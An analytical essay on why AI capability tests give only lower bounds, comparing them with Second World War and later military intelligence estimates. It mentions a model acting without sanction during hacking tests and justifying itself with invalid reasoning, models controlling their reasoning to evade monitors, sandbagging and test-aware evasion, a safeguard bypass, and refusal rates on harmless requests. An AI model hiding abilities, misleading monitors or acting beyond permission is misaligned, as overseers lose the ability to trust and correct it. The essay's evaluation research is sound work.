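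A limited release helps when the developer knows what kind of capability is dangerous but not how strong it is. If Astra is better at hacking than the tests showed, the restrictions also cover the extra ability. They don't help if the dangerous ability is in an area the developer left unrestricted, or if a criminal takes over a vetted user's account. Safeguards can also fail. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, so about one in 12 got past its refusals, although OpenAI has further filters.

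OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about biology, where Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human help. It ran four tests of biological prediction as proxies:

| Proxy task | Astra's best result | Level that would indicate Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a viral shell package successfully | 0.528 | 0.600 |
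| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI calls the levels preliminary and admits they were difficult to set for the last three tasks, for which it relied partly on a survey of 14 experts. On the first task, Astra's result was 12% below the level and almost identical to its predecessor's. OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. In biology, however, it used them to conclude that Astra was not Critical, and it published no estimate of how much the results might improve with better elicitation.

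### Claude Opus 5.5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month as Astra's, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The second judgement rested largely on the comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. A better scaffold or more skilled testers could overturn this conclusion, because it depends on things neither model managed to do. Later tests are less likely to overturn OpenAI's cyber designation, because Astra had already broken into the browser and the operating system.

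Anthropic has relied on comparisons for other models too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the company wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save a lot of work and are reasonable when the new model really is weaker, but they can miss the total effect of a series of small improvements. If a fully assessed model is followed by four models that each score 5 points higher than the last, and the developer compares each only with its predecessor, the fourth will be 20 points above the assessed model even though no comparison showed a large gain. Repeating the full assessment from time to time would catch this.

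Wrongly judging that a model is below a capability threshold does less harm if the developer applies that threshold's safeguards anyway. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2, but gave it the protections for both. The site argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards concluding that a threshold has not been crossed. It favours adding intermediate warning levels, which would work much like a safety margin.

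### Testing again after release

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each new model. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three days in September. It corrected medical scores that a faulty configuration had distorted and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

Retesting can show what new scaffolds and products add to an old model, and can correct mistakes in the original tests. But users may find an improvement before the developer does. If the developer tests every six months, an improvement that appears at a random time goes unexamined for three months on average, and longer if the developer doesn't know about the new software. Retesting also helps little once people have downloaded copies of the model.

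### What the EU and outside reviewers ask of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities. They also agree to reduce the risk that they elicit too little of what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives its testers. They may need to adjust the computing power, scaffold and tools, or train the model further. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and the test set-up must match how the companies expect people to use the model.

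The Code also calls for safety margins that account for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but it does not specify how large the margins should be. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information from developers, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*).

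Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which margins and restricted features cover least. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without such a limit it is hard to say how large a margin should be. However, Stelling and colleagues judged only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some frameworks have also changed since then.

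### Publishing results as lower bounds

Readers can easily mistake a model's failure on a test for an inability to do the task. One proposal is to publish each result as a lower bound, with the conditions of the test. It builds on recommendations by McFadyen and colleagues to report scores at several token budgets, and by Gringras and Salahshoor to state the model version, tools and scaffold. Irregular's result would then read "at least 86 of 226 challenges, without public internet access", followed by the token budget and the number of attempts. OpenAI partly does this in Astra's system card, where it warns that more prompting, further training, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability than it observed.

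Some scores, though, are too high to be lower bounds on a model's capability. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench may be inflated by what the model remembered from training. A score may also reflect the scaffold more than the model. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a tiny model that found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the hand-written components, the model found none by their main measure, which required it to crash the program, so the score of nine is a lower bound for the system but not for the model alone.

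Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI then counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised the score to 54, or 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out instead. OpenAI calls its adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment corrects only for refusals and evasive answers. With better tools, the model might also have answered some of the remaining six questions correctly.

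Reporting a result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, makes it easier to interpret and to compare with later results, but a lower bound cannot support an argument that the system lacks a capability.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could check claims that outsiders now have to accept, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities. With access to training records and staff, they could look for evidence of suppression, and they could start months before the release instead of days.

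*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings on how to make the results of these commitments useful, argues that evaluators can have access to a model and still learn little. The UK AISI tested whether Astra had abilities that would help it evade monitoring, and found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it could not say whether the model would evade monitors in practice. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

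Access can also produce evidence that the public never sees, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a report on hacking or weapons could help attackers. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay and to publish has a reason to avoid conflict with it. Embedding evaluators in a company is therefore likely to inform them more than it informs outsiders. For outsiders to benefit as well, evaluators would need to choose their own tests, have time to finish them and be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

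### The costs of too much caution

A developer that overestimates a model, or sets its margin too wide, restricts people who would have done no harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this could interrupt long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Security staff without special access lose most of the model's help in confirming flaws, although attackers may find the same flaws with other tools.

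SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards illustrates the trade-off. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million requests Astra would refuse about 167 more harmful ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. The increase in harmless refusals is probably smaller in practice, because test questions tend to be closer to the borderline than everyday ones, and in OpenAI's own test wrongful refusals rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. Even 37,000 unnecessary refusals may be worth it if one of the 167 requests could have led to an epidemic.

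Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Riegler and colleagues launched 225 automated attacks on the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge rated 40% of them successful. One of the researchers read the answers behind that figure and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often counted refusals as successes because of their format. One reader's judgment is not conclusive, but three automated graders using a stricter standard also rated a much smaller share harmful, between about 2% and 12%.

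In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a method of bypassing the safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that these flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. There was no agreed way to measure how much the method added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale on which such a finding scores zero if a publicly available tool can achieve the same result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help.

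## How armies estimated an opponent's defences before battle

An *intelligence estimate* is a military staff's written judgement of an opponent's strength, dispositions and options. A commander needs one before a battle to decide where to attack, how many troops to send and how long to bombard first. The US Army lesson plan *Intelligence Estimate* lists the five parts of the usual American form: the mission, the area of operations, the enemy situation, the enemy's capabilities and the conclusions.

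In the American forces of the Second World War, an intelligence section on the commander's staff estimated the enemy's defences. Under the War Department's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940), the section's officers collected information, judged how accurate it was likely to be and what it meant, and estimated what the enemy could do. They drew on several kinds of source, each of which missed different things.

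Photographs from aircraft covered a wide area, and a series of them showed what the enemy had built between flights. They were much less reliable as evidence that something was absent, since a hillside that looked empty might have guns under nets. *Intelligence and Reconnaissance*, a chapter of the US Army's 1941 operations manual, cautions that negative information from the air is frequently unreliable because of bad weather, darkness, forest, anti-aircraft fire and the enemy's efforts to hide.

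Captured papers could name the units in a garrison and their commanders, which photographs rarely did, but they began to go out of date as soon as the enemy moved anyone. Information from prisoners had the same limitation. Ground patrols could see details up close but could not get far behind the enemy's front, and an island had no front to patrol before a landing. Navies sent submarines to take photographs through the periscope, and later sent swimmers to examine the beaches.

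Intercepted radio messages could reveal plans as well as positions. In May 1942 American codebreakers knew that Japan was preparing a large attack on a place it called "AF", which they thought was Midway. To check, they had the base at Midway announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and they soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water (Elder, 2006, *Intelligence in War*). Admiral Nimitz placed three carriers north of the island, and Japan lost four carriers in the battle that followed. The trick would have failed if the Japanese had realised that the uncoded message was meant for them.

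A strength estimate usually began with the *order of battle*, a list of the enemy units believed to be present. The staff estimated the number of men in each unit, often by assuming it was at normal strength, then added up the numbers and compared the total with the positions in the photographs. The total was too low if the list missed a unit, and too high if the units were short of men.

### Capabilities and intentions

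American doctrine told intelligence officers to report what the enemy could do and to be wary of guessing what he would do. Abbot Smith, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), quotes the official definition of enemy capabilities as the courses of action that the enemy is physically capable of and that would affect the commander's mission. An officer could report, for example, that "the enemy can counterattack the beach at night with five battalions", but saying that the enemy will counterattack would be a prediction, and Smith thought that predictions depended partly on divination and luck.

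The US Army adopted this approach after the First World War. Until then, intelligence officers had tried to work out the enemy's mission and deduce his next move from it. In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, Kehm recalls that an instructor at the Army's staff college argued for the change using the example of the German general von Kluck. In 1914 von Kluck changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders, so even a perfect reading of his intentions in the morning would have been wrong by the evening.

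An example with invented figures shows how the doctrine could change a decision. A commander can land on either of two beaches, and his staff estimates the chance of success against each thing the defender can do:

| Landing place | Defender fights on the beach | Defender holds the hills inland | Defender counterattacks at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| West | 70% | 65% | 70% |

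A commander who is sure that the enemy will fight on the beach lands in the south. If the enemy holds the hills instead, the commander's chance of success is only 30%. A commander who considers all three capabilities would probably land in the west, where his chances are reasonable whatever the enemy does. *The Exercise of Command*, another chapter of the 1941 manual, recommends the second approach and warns against "the unwarranted belief that he has discovered the enemy's intentions".

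Critics complained that the doctrine made commanders too cautious. Kehm agrees that it often did, but blames officers who prepared only for the enemy's most dangerous capability. In his view, these officers had gone back to guessing, because they assumed the enemy would use that capability. The doctrine also allowed an intelligence officer to say which capability the enemy was most likely to use, provided he had evidence.

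Kehm also criticised officers who filled their lists with remote possibilities, and those who made one forecast and never updated it, although capabilities change. Germany's ability to oppose a landing in Normandy, for example, was far more limited in June 1944 than anyone could have predicted in September 1943. He also thought the doctrine gave too little weight to intentions. Japanese garrisons were so likely to fight to the death that their physical ability to do anything else hardly mattered. Later US Marine Corps doctrine, in *Intelligence Theory*, calls for assessing intentions as well as capabilities.

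Smith and Kehm disagreed about whether to consider the other side's response when judging a capability. Smith distinguished "gross" capabilities, which ignore opposition, from "net" ones, which allow for it. China's ability to keep 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross capability, while Israel's ability to defeat any of its immediate neighbours was a net one. Kehm replied that gross capabilities have no practical meaning, because the Soviet Union could do almost anything if unopposed. On either view, an intelligence officer who knows every weapon the enemy owns still has to work out how the enemy will perform against his own side's forces and tactics, which he may know less well than the planners do.

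### Tarawa, November 1943

Betio, the main island of Tarawa atoll in the central Pacific, is about two miles long and less than half a mile wide. The planners of the American landing are usually credited with counting its garrison well. Their estimate is most often given as 2,500 to 2,700 troops. They used aerial photographs, pictures taken by the submarine *Nautilus* and other intelligence. In one well-known calculation, they counted the latrines the Japanese had built over the water and worked out how many men would need them.

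After the battle, the Marine Corps put the garrison at 4,836. About 2,600 were trained naval troops, and the other 2,200 or so belonged to construction units and included many Korean labourers. The estimate was therefore very close to the number of trained troops, but little more than half the number of people on the island. Some of the construction workers also fought.

The planners had much poorer information about the water. A coral reef surrounds Betio, and the ordinary landing boats needed up to four feet of water to cross it. Old charts and the advice of people who had sailed there suggested there would be about five feet at high tide. On the morning of 20 November there were about three. The first three waves of marines crossed the reef in tracked amphibious vehicles. Most of the marines behind them came in boats, which ran aground at the edge of the reef, and the men had to wade several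 hundred yards under machine-gun fire. About 1,000 Americans died in the three-day battle.

The planners misjudged the tide, although they knew it might be too low. Frank Holland, a New Zealander who had lived on the atoll for years, told them that the water would not be deep enough. The division's commander thought there was an even chance that his men would have to wade, and his staff had pressed for more amphibious vehicles. The planners had no reliable tide tables to settle the question, and they went ahead on the planned date. In 1987 the physicist Donald Olson explained the low water. The moon was at its last quarter, when the sun's pull partly cancels the moon's, and it was also near its farthest point from the Earth, so the tide hardly rose for two days.

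The navy also overestimated the damage its bombardment would do. Many of the bunkers had roofs of logs, sand and concrete that only a direct hit from a heavy shell could break. Wading ashore would have been much less deadly if the shells had destroyed these bunkers, so the tide does not explain all the losses.

### Iwo Jima, February 1945

American planners had far more information about Iwo Jima, a volcanic island of about eight square miles on the way to Tokyo. *Iwo Jima*, the Marine Corps' official history (Bartley, 1954), reports that aircraft flew 371 photographic missions while the staff was planning the landing. In June 1944, troops on Saipan had captured papers about Iwo Jima's garrison. The submarine *Spearfish* watched the coast through its periscope in December. Interpreters from all the main units then met on Guam to combine their information on a single map of the defences. The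 island had no reef, and underwater demolition teams were to examine the beaches two days before the landing.

On 6 January the intelligence staff estimated that there were between 13,200 and 13,900 men on the island. The total came from a list of units:

| Part of the garrison | Estimated men |
|---|---|
| Army | 10,600 to 10,800 |
| Navy | 1,900 to 2,400 |
| Construction workers | 700 |

The foreword to the official history gives the number of defenders as more than 20,000, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nightmare in Hell* gives it as about 21,000. If there were about 21,000, the January estimate was about a third too low.

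The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Intelligence*, a chapter of the naval commander's report, is more favourable to the intelligence staff. It describes the early information from captured documents and charts as "fairly accurate" on terrain, the surrounding sea and enemy troop strength, but gives no figures to support this. The assessment may refer more to the list of units than to the total number of troops. Bartley mentions a "sharp upward revision" of the estimated enemy strength after new photographs in early 1945 but gives no new total, so the commanders may have expected more men on the day of the landing than they had in early January. They strengthened the assault force in mid-February, partly because they had reconsidered the enemy's strength. Still, the published numbers better support the official history's view that the staff underestimated the garrison.

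The most likely reason is that the papers from Saipan described the garrison as it was in the first half of 1944, and Japan kept reinforcing it after that. American submarines sank some of the troop ships, and about 1,500 soldiers were lost, but many others arrived. Bartley adds that information on the Japanese naval units was noticeably lacking. The staff also believed that General Kuribayashi, who commanded the defence on Iwo Jima, had his headquarters on another island.

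Photographs gave a good count of some weapons and a very poor count of others. In the table, the first two columns of numbers are Bartley's counts of positions visible by each date, leaving out empty ones, and the last is what the Naval History and Heritage Command says was on the island:

| Weapon | Seen by 3 December | Seen by 10 February | On the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft guns, including dual-purpose guns | 167 | 245 | about 300 |
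| Artillery | 79 | 72 | 438 |
| Anti-tank guns | 18 | 3 | 69 |

The categories may not match exactly, because the figure of 438 may include mortars, which Bartley's count does not list separately, but the contrast is still large. Anti-aircraft guns need a clear view of the sky and reveal their positions when they fire at aircraft, while the Japanese could keep their artillery under cover and silent until the landing. The numbers of visible anti-tank positions and of guns in the open fell during the winter. The senior intelligence officer suspected that such falling counts might be misleading, because the number of blockhouses and pillboxes had risen and each could have a gun inside. He was probably right, but he could not tell from the photographs how many did.

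The Pacific Fleet reported that the Americans' final map included the great majority of the defensive installations, but the Naval History and Heritage Command says that most artillery positions remained unlocated. Both could be true, because "installations" also covers trenches, pillboxes and machine-gun nests, which far outnumbered the guns. The fleet also reported that troops found many mortar positions only when they stepped into them or noticed them in passing. Old vegetation had grown over many of the pillboxes and cave entrances. One cave had nine entrances and a main passage about 800 yards long, with two command posts and an aid station inside.

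The staff also had to judge how the Japanese would fight. They saw beach and coastal positions for only four of the nine infantry battalions they had identified and concluded that the other five were in reserve for a counterattack. Their list of Japanese capabilities put a defence at the water's edge first and a night attack on the beachhead second. They recognised that the Japanese might hold the high ground to the last man, but mainly after a failed counterattack. They expected no large concentrations of artillery fire.

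Kuribayashi instead let the first troops land, waited until the beaches were crowded and then opened an extremely heavy barrage. He forbade wasteful mass charges. Medical planners had assumed the island would fall in 14 days, but it took 36. The undercount of men and guns contributed to the delay, as did the expectation that the Japanese would fight much as they had before.

Planners knew from studying the beaches that the sand would be too soft for wheeled vehicles, and brought more than eight miles of metal matting to lay over it. But soldiers unexpectedly had trouble using their SCR-625 mine detectors on the sand, and the Japanese had laid rows of mines four feet apart behind some of the landing beaches. Geologists who tested a sample found that it contained magnetite, a magnetic iron mineral, and that a strong hand magnet picked up about 40% of the grains. A photograph could not have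 shown that the sand was magnetic, but a small sample brought back in advance might have.

### Kyushu, planned for November 1945

The invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, never took place, because Japan surrendered in August. The estimates made for it still show how quickly a count can go out of date. *Estimate of the Enemy Situation*, a study of the invasion plans, follows them from March to August:

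| Date in 1945 | Staff | Troops in southern Kyushu | Aircraft available to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | General MacArthur's headquarters | 80,000 to 85,000, with two more divisions by November | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| 29 July | General MacArthur's headquarters | 206,000 | No new figure given |
| 1 August | US Sixth Army | About 196,000 | About 10,000, including trainers |

By the end of July, the estimated number of Japanese troops was about two and a half times the April figure. Planners had sized the invasion force to outnumber the defenders in the south three to one. MacArthur's staff now warned that the ratio might fall to one to one if Japan kept sending reinforcements.

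The main source was intercepted radio traffic, which identified the Japanese units. Staffs used photographs to check the build-up and find fixed defences, but for a long time they had too few photographs. Most earlier landings in the central Pacific had been on islands that Japan could no longer reinforce, so an accurate troop count stayed accurate until the battle, though Iwo Jima was a partial exception. Kyushu was part of the Japanese homeland and could be reinforced from the rest of the country.

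The 1941 manual required planners to consider whether, when and in what strength the enemy could be reinforced. They did so in the April estimate, but set the limit too low. In March, MacArthur's staff had judged that Japan could use at most ten combat divisions on Kyushu. After the surrender, Japanese records showed 14. The planners had also expected a slower build-up. By 1 July, southern Kyushu alone already had as many divisions as they had expected on the whole island by November.

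The aircraft estimates differed for another reason, which was how each staff treated Japan's intentions. MacArthur's staff believed that Japan would save most of its aircraft for a decisive battle near Tokyo in 1946, and so expected it to sacrifice no more than 500 to 800 against the landing on Kyushu. The Sixth Army's staff assumed that Japan might commit everything to Kyushu, and counted training aircraft too, because a suicide pilot could use one. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later found about 9,000 aircraft in the home islands available for suicide attacks. The Sixth Army's count was much closer to that figure, though nobody can know how many of them Japan would have used.

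### Sinai, October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence had good information about the Egyptian army from photographs, intercepted messages, agents and observers along the canal, and had seen the troops and bridging equipment gather. But it rated the chance of war as low until the last hours. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed a fixed belief that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel. Analysts used this estimate of Egypt's intentions to explain away what they could see of its capabilities.

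Israel also knew which missiles Egypt had. It had lost aircraft to Soviet-made SA-2 and SA-3 anti-aircraft missiles in 1970, and its analysts knew that Egypt had since received the mobile SA-6, although they had no experience of it in combat. They had also studied the Sagger, a guided anti-tank missile that a soldier could carry in a case. But Israeli commanders underestimated the effect of using these weapons together in large numbers.

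A dense belt of Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles west of the canal protected the crossing and a strip a few miles wide on the eastern side. Under this cover, Egyptian infantry crossed with an unusually large supply of Saggers and rocket-propelled grenades, some of them taken from units that stayed behind. Israeli plans relied on the air force to hold back an attack while tanks rushed to the canal. The air force could not give the tanks close support without flying within range of the anti-aircraft missiles, and the tanks had too little infantry and artillery with them to drive off the Sagger crews.

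Israel had nearly 300 tanks in Sinai when the attack began, and about two-thirds of them were out of action by the next day. It lost about 100 aircraft on both fronts during the war, roughly half of them in the first few days. These figures vary somewhat between accounts and include losses from all causes, not just missiles.

Events on 14 October support the view that the combination mattered more than any single weapon. Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their prepared positions and mostly beyond the cover of the anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt lost around 200 tanks or more that day, many times the Israeli losses. Its forces still had the same kinds of missile, but not in the arrangement that had made them so effective.

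The early losses had causes other than massed missiles. Several later studies attribute more of the destroyed Israeli tanks to other tanks and short-range rockets than to Saggers. The Israeli air force had prepared an operation against the Egyptian missile batteries, but stopped it after the first stage on 7 October to send aircraft to the Golan, where the situation seemed more desperate. Because the attack was a surprise, most of Israel's reserves had not yet reached the front. An earlier warning would have helped, as would better knowledge of how the weapons worked together. Success in 1967 may also have made the Israelis overconfident. Elder counts the air strike that opened that war among the battles that good intelligence helped to win, and it gave Israeli planners good reason to trust their air force.

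### Kuwait, February 1991

Before the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, its intelligence staffs estimated that Iraq had about 540,000 troops in Kuwait and southern Iraq. They identified the Iraqi divisions from satellite and aerial photographs, intercepted signals and other reports, then assumed that most were close to full strength.

Two official American studies later arrived at much lower numbers. One was a 1992 report by the House Armed Services Committee, and the other was the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* of 1993:

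| | Wartime estimate | House committee | Air Power Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops when the air war began, 17 January | about 540,000 | 362,000 | at most 336,000 |
| Troops when the ground war began, 24 February | about 540,000 | 183,000 | 200,000 to 222,000 |
| Tanks when the air war began | about 4,280 | not compared here | about 3,475 |

The later numbers are also estimates, based largely on what captured Iraqi officers said about their units. Prisoners may have come more often from the weakest divisions, which would make the totals too low. But the two studies roughly agree, and even their higher figures are far below the wartime estimate.

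The staffs had identified most of the units correctly, and their main error was assuming that the units were at full strength. The House committee started from a nominal strength of 547,000 and calculated that 185,000 men were never there, because their units had arrived short of men or had sent soldiers on leave. Another 153,000 deserted during the five weeks of bombing, and about 26,000 were killed or wounded. By the committee's count, the men who were never there made up about half of the difference between the nominal strength and the number left to face the ground attack, deserters 42%, and the killed and wounded 7%.

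The estimate for tanks was more accurate, which fits this explanation. Tanks are visible from above, and the estimate was about 23% too high, while the estimate for troops at the start of the air war was at least 60% too high by the Air Power Survey's figure. A photograph of a trench system shows how many men it was built for, which may be very different from the number inside.

The coalition also expected the Iraqis to fight harder than they did. Planners prepared for chemical attacks and for thousands of casualties at the minefields and trenches along the border. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and fewer than 150 Americans died in combat in the whole war. Lower Iraqi troop numbers were part of the reason, along with poor morale, the bombing and the coalition's much better equipment. The overestimate probably led the coalition to bring more troops than it needed, which added expense and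 delay but made the attack safer.

The coalition overestimated some of Iraq's capabilities but underestimated its nuclear weapons programme. After the war, international inspectors found that the programme had many more sites than the coalition had known about when it chose its targets.

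## Where the comparison with pre-battle intelligence holds and where it fails

An intelligence staff before a battle and a team testing an AI model both have to judge what they haven't seen from what they have. No published work appears to pair particular battles with particular gaps in AI testing, so the pairings in this table and the judgments of how well they fit are original.

| Battle | What the staff misjudged | Gap in AI testing | Fit |
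|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, 1945 | Artillery hidden until the landing | Abilities a model does not show in tests | Good for sandbagging, loose otherwise |
| Sinai, 1973 | Known missiles used together in large numbers | Gains from better scaffolds | Good |
| Tarawa, 1943 | The depth of water over the reef | A setting the testers did not foresee | Poor |
| Kyushu, planned for 1945 | Troops that arrived after the estimate | Improvement after release | Partial |
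| Kuwait, 1991 | Units far below full strength | Scores that overstate a model's usefulness | Good |

### How well the pairings fit

On Iwo Jima, the Americans had spotted about four-fifths of the anti-aircraft guns but only about a sixth of the artillery, so no single correction would have fixed both counts. AI testers face similar unevenness. In experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, many methods recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but few recovered hidden programming ability. The causes usually differ, however, since the Japanese hid their guns on purpose, while a model most often underperforms because of a weak prompt or scaffold.

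The Sinai pairing fits better, because Egypt's missiles protected its army far less once the tanks had advanced beyond the missiles' range, although the weapons were the same. GPT-6 Astra likewise did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in one harness than in another, at the same reasoning effort. But Egypt had assembled its combination of weapons before the war, so Israel could at least in principle have studied it, whereas testers can't study a scaffold that nobody has written yet.

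Tarawa is not a good example of an unforeseen setting, because the planners had foreseen the low water and gone ahead. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, distinguishes a "situational" surprise, which comes from a known threat that analysts thought improbable, from a "fundamental" one, which nobody had considered. He puts the 1973 war in the first group and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the second, because American intelligence had not been asked to look for the use of hijacked airliners as weapons. By his definition, the tide at Tarawa was at most a situational surprise.

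The difference matters for inability arguments. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), such an argument assumes that the developer has listed every relevant capability, and that the tests cover the whole list or reliably predict the results of any missing tests. The planners at Tarawa had the water depth on their list but misjudged it. Tarawa more closely resembles the case of the agents' message board, which a team at OpenAI noticed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The magnetic sand on Iwo Jima, which interfered with mine detectors, better matches an unforeseen setting, although it had much less effect on the battle.

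Bar also describes a "streetlight effect", in which an intelligence service asks for information about the threats it already knows, and the answers strengthen its belief that those are the threats that matter. AI testing is open to the same error because assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, look for capabilities the developer specified beforehand.

The estimates for Kyushu went out of date as Japan sent more troops, and a capability assessment can also go out of date. UK AISI counts new third-party agent frameworks among the developments that may let users draw out new capabilities. But Japan had a limited number of divisions, and the Americans could track them by intercepting radio traffic. Many unconnected people can improve a model, and nobody knows how far they can improve it. The American staffs also corrected their figures before any troops had to land, whereas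 a developer who retests after release may find that people are already using the improvement.

In Kuwait, the coalition identified most Iraqi units correctly but assumed that they were at full strength. People make the same kind of mistake when they see a model score highly on written virology questions and assume that it will make novices competent in a laboratory. The size of the error is less certain for AI, because the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit but was too small to rule one out.

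### What evaluators can do that no staff could

Soldiers have a crude form of elicitation called reconnaissance by fire, in which they shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone shoots back. A disciplined garrison can defeat it by holding its fire. Evaluators have much better methods. They can run a model hundreds of times, change the scaffold and compare the results, or train a copy on the task to see whether its score jumps. An intelligence staff could not have rerun the battle against Kuribayashi's garrison or retrained a copy of the garrison to find its guns.

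Evaluators can also go back to a system after something has gone wrong. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) examined unsanctioned actions that Anthropic's model took during the institute's hacking tests in July. The institute also shared the transcripts with METR for independent review. Even so, it found the behaviour hard to interpret because the model's reasoning included invalid justifications for its actions. Such reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors a model for misconduct.

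The size of this advantage depends on who the evaluator is. A developer often has weeks or months with a finished model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outside evaluators mostly send requests through an API, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Even the METR and Redwood Research staff who spent six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that independent evaluation groups lack the resources to keep pace with developers. An outside evaluator with two weeks and an API may therefore be closer to a military staff's position than the comparison first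 suggests.

### Opponents that hide and models that mostly do not

In 1973, Egypt aimed its deception at what Israel was watching. Copple (2024) explains in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Egypt's army had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts had come to expect a surge of troops. Shortly before the attack, Egypt called up reservists for the exercise and then announced the release of 20,000 of them. Meanwhile, Israel's head of military intelligence was monitoring Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt had decided not to attempt.

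To deceive its testers this well, a model would have to identify which results they cared about and produce a believable pattern of failures. Models have some of the necessary abilities, but the experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that, as of April 2026, they mostly lacked the tendency to use them this way. The comparison with an enemy garrison therefore exaggerates the danger of concealment by an ordinary model.

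For a model that testers do suspect of hiding something, *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) offers malware analysis as a different precedent. Some malicious software behaves harmlessly when it detects that someone is analysing it, and security researchers have spent decades learning to deal with this. Their work resembles AI testing more closely than pre-battle intelligence does, because they have a copy of the program and can run it as often as they like. The paper recommends testing an agent in several harnesses and reporting the worst result, then testing it again at unpredictable times after release. It acknowledges that the evidence of such evasion by AI is still preliminary and comes from controlled conditions.

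### When the developer assesses its own product

AI developers do much of the assessment of their own models, whereas no commander would accept the enemy's own account of his defences. A closer parallel is Bar's account of the period before the Iranian revolution, when American, British, French and Israeli intelligence relied on the Shah's security service to judge how stable his government was. Bar thinks this was a mistake because such a service will never admit to failing in its main task.

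AI developers do not always play down what their models can do. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its own highest risk category for hacking and restricted the model as a result. A developer can also have reasons to err in either direction, since a low estimate of a model's abilities makes it easier to release and a high one may impress investors. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety, advises analysts to treat AI companies as interested parties even when their disclosures are technically accurate.

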